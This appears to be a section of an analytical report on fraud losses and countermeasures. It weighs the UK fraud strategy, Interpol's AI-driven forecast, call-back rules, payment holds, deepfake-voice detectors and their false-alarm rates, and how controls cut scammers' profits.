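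The UK government announced its new fraud strategy only in March 2026, so these figures can't show whether it works, but the 2025 losses will be a useful baseline for evaluating it. The strategy provides more than £250 million over three years, including £30 million for an Online Crime Centre where police, banks, telecoms companies and technology platforms will jointly block messages and freeze accounts. The strategy will cost about £83 million a year, or 6.5 per cent of what UK Finance says criminals stole in 2025, so even a modest reduction in fraud could justify the spending.

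The British government has also pointed to raids abroad, including one that closed an Indian call centre. The centre had cost British victims nearly £400,000, about 0.03 per cent of the UK Finance total. Closing such a centre helps the people it would have called next, but police would need to close a great many to noticeably reduce national losses.

### The forecast of a sharp rise

Interpol expects fraud to "escalate significantly" over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming more available and it is easy to start committing fraud. The emphasis on AI seems to be Interpol's own interpretation, because the questionnaire behind the forecast, as Interpol describes it, didn't ask member countries what would cause the growth.

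Singapore's experience is evidence against the simple forecast that better AI inevitably leads to larger losses. Singaporeans are wealthy, do much of their business online and face the same criminals and tools as people elsewhere, yet reported cases have fallen for two years. Losses rose in the UK, where the same AI was available, so the difference must have other causes. These could include payment controls, scammers' choice of targets and how each country counts scams.

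Losses in Singapore could have fallen even if AI helped scammers. Suppose that AI lets scammers make 50 per cent more attempts, while new controls halve the share that succeed. Losses would then fall by a quarter, instead of by half as they would have without AI. Interpol's forecast of total losses could therefore be wrong even if Interpol is right about AI's effect on criminals, because losses also depend on how quickly governments and banks respond.

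### Calling back and delaying payments

The Asian payment frauds described earlier offer some evidence for call-back rules, which require an employee to confirm an unusual payment through a number the company already has. In five of the seven cases, the victim discovered the fraud when they spoke to the real executive, official or supplier. The same conversation before payment would probably have prevented the loss. But police rarely publicise failed attempts, so these cases can't show how often call-back rules work.

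The main objection to call-backs is the time they take. If a company makes 10,000 payments a year and each call costs $5 in staff time, confirming every payment costs $50,000. Confirming only the 300 or so that go to new or changed accounts costs about $1,500, and the rule still covers most of the frauds in those cases. A call-back can also fail if criminals control the phone number. The South American group described earlier had taken over its victims' phone numbers, so it could have answered a bank's call itself.

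Banks can give customers more time to notice a fraud by holding unusual payments for a day. In the Singapore cases, a one-day hold might have saved the commodity firm whose supplier exposed the fraud the next day. It would not have helped the firm that took four days to find out. A four-day hold would have given both firms enough time, but it would also delay people buying a house or paying an urgent bill. A romance-baiting victim who has trusted a scammer for months is unlikely to change their mind within four days.

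### Detecting deepfakes and suspicious accounts

Software that detects cloned voices can flag far more honest customers than criminals, because most calls are genuine. The detector in Müller and Choong's listening experiment was right about 94.5 per cent of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, and 100 of a bank's 100,000 calls used a clone, it would catch about 95 of the clones but also flag about 5,500 honest customers, or 58 for every clone caught. If the bank blocked every flagged call, the harm to customers could easily outweigh the benefit.

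A false alarm does much less harm if it only leads to another check. A company could run a detector during video meetings about large transfers and call the executive back after any alarm. But if the company already calls back before every large transfer, the detector adds little protection. It also can't catch a person who mimics the executive well or a message written by AI.

Banks can look for suspicious payments and accounts whether or not the criminal used AI. Nitin Chugh of the State Bank of India told a conference covered by Finextra that fraud in India rarely involves hacking into an account. Victims usually send the money themselves after threats, which Chugh called "not something that a rule engine can solve for". Because the account holder makes the payment on their usual device, a system that checks only for a stolen login will approve it.

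Chugh said that banks can now predict which accounts are likely to be used to move stolen money. This could work better than judging the victim's behaviour, because one such account may receive money from many victims. He gave no figures for how often the predictions are right. A customer whom software wrongly identifies as a money mule may lose access to wages or rent money.

Another speaker, from the software company Merlynn, described making digital copies of a bank's experts that could work through "a million alerts". The speaker was describing Merlynn's own product and gave no test results. Such software would need to avoid wrongly dismissing alerts, because an error rate of even 1 per cent would leave 10,000 of a million alerts unexamined.

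### Which controls reduce profit most

In the ViKing experiment on automated scam calls, well-informed people were less than half as likely to be deceived. This suggests that traditional prevention messages can still help, although Interpol writes that AI has made them largely ineffective. Even so, each successful scam against a well-informed person would have cost the scammer only about $1.20.

The cost model from the previous section shows why stopping payments matters more when AI makes attempts cheap. In that example, a scammer using AI makes an average profit of $13.32 on each $0.50 attempt. Doubling the cost of an attempt, for instance by closing the scammer's social media accounts more often, reduces the profit by 4 per cent, to $12.82. If banks stop half of the payments that would otherwise go through, the profit falls by 52 per cent, to $6.41.
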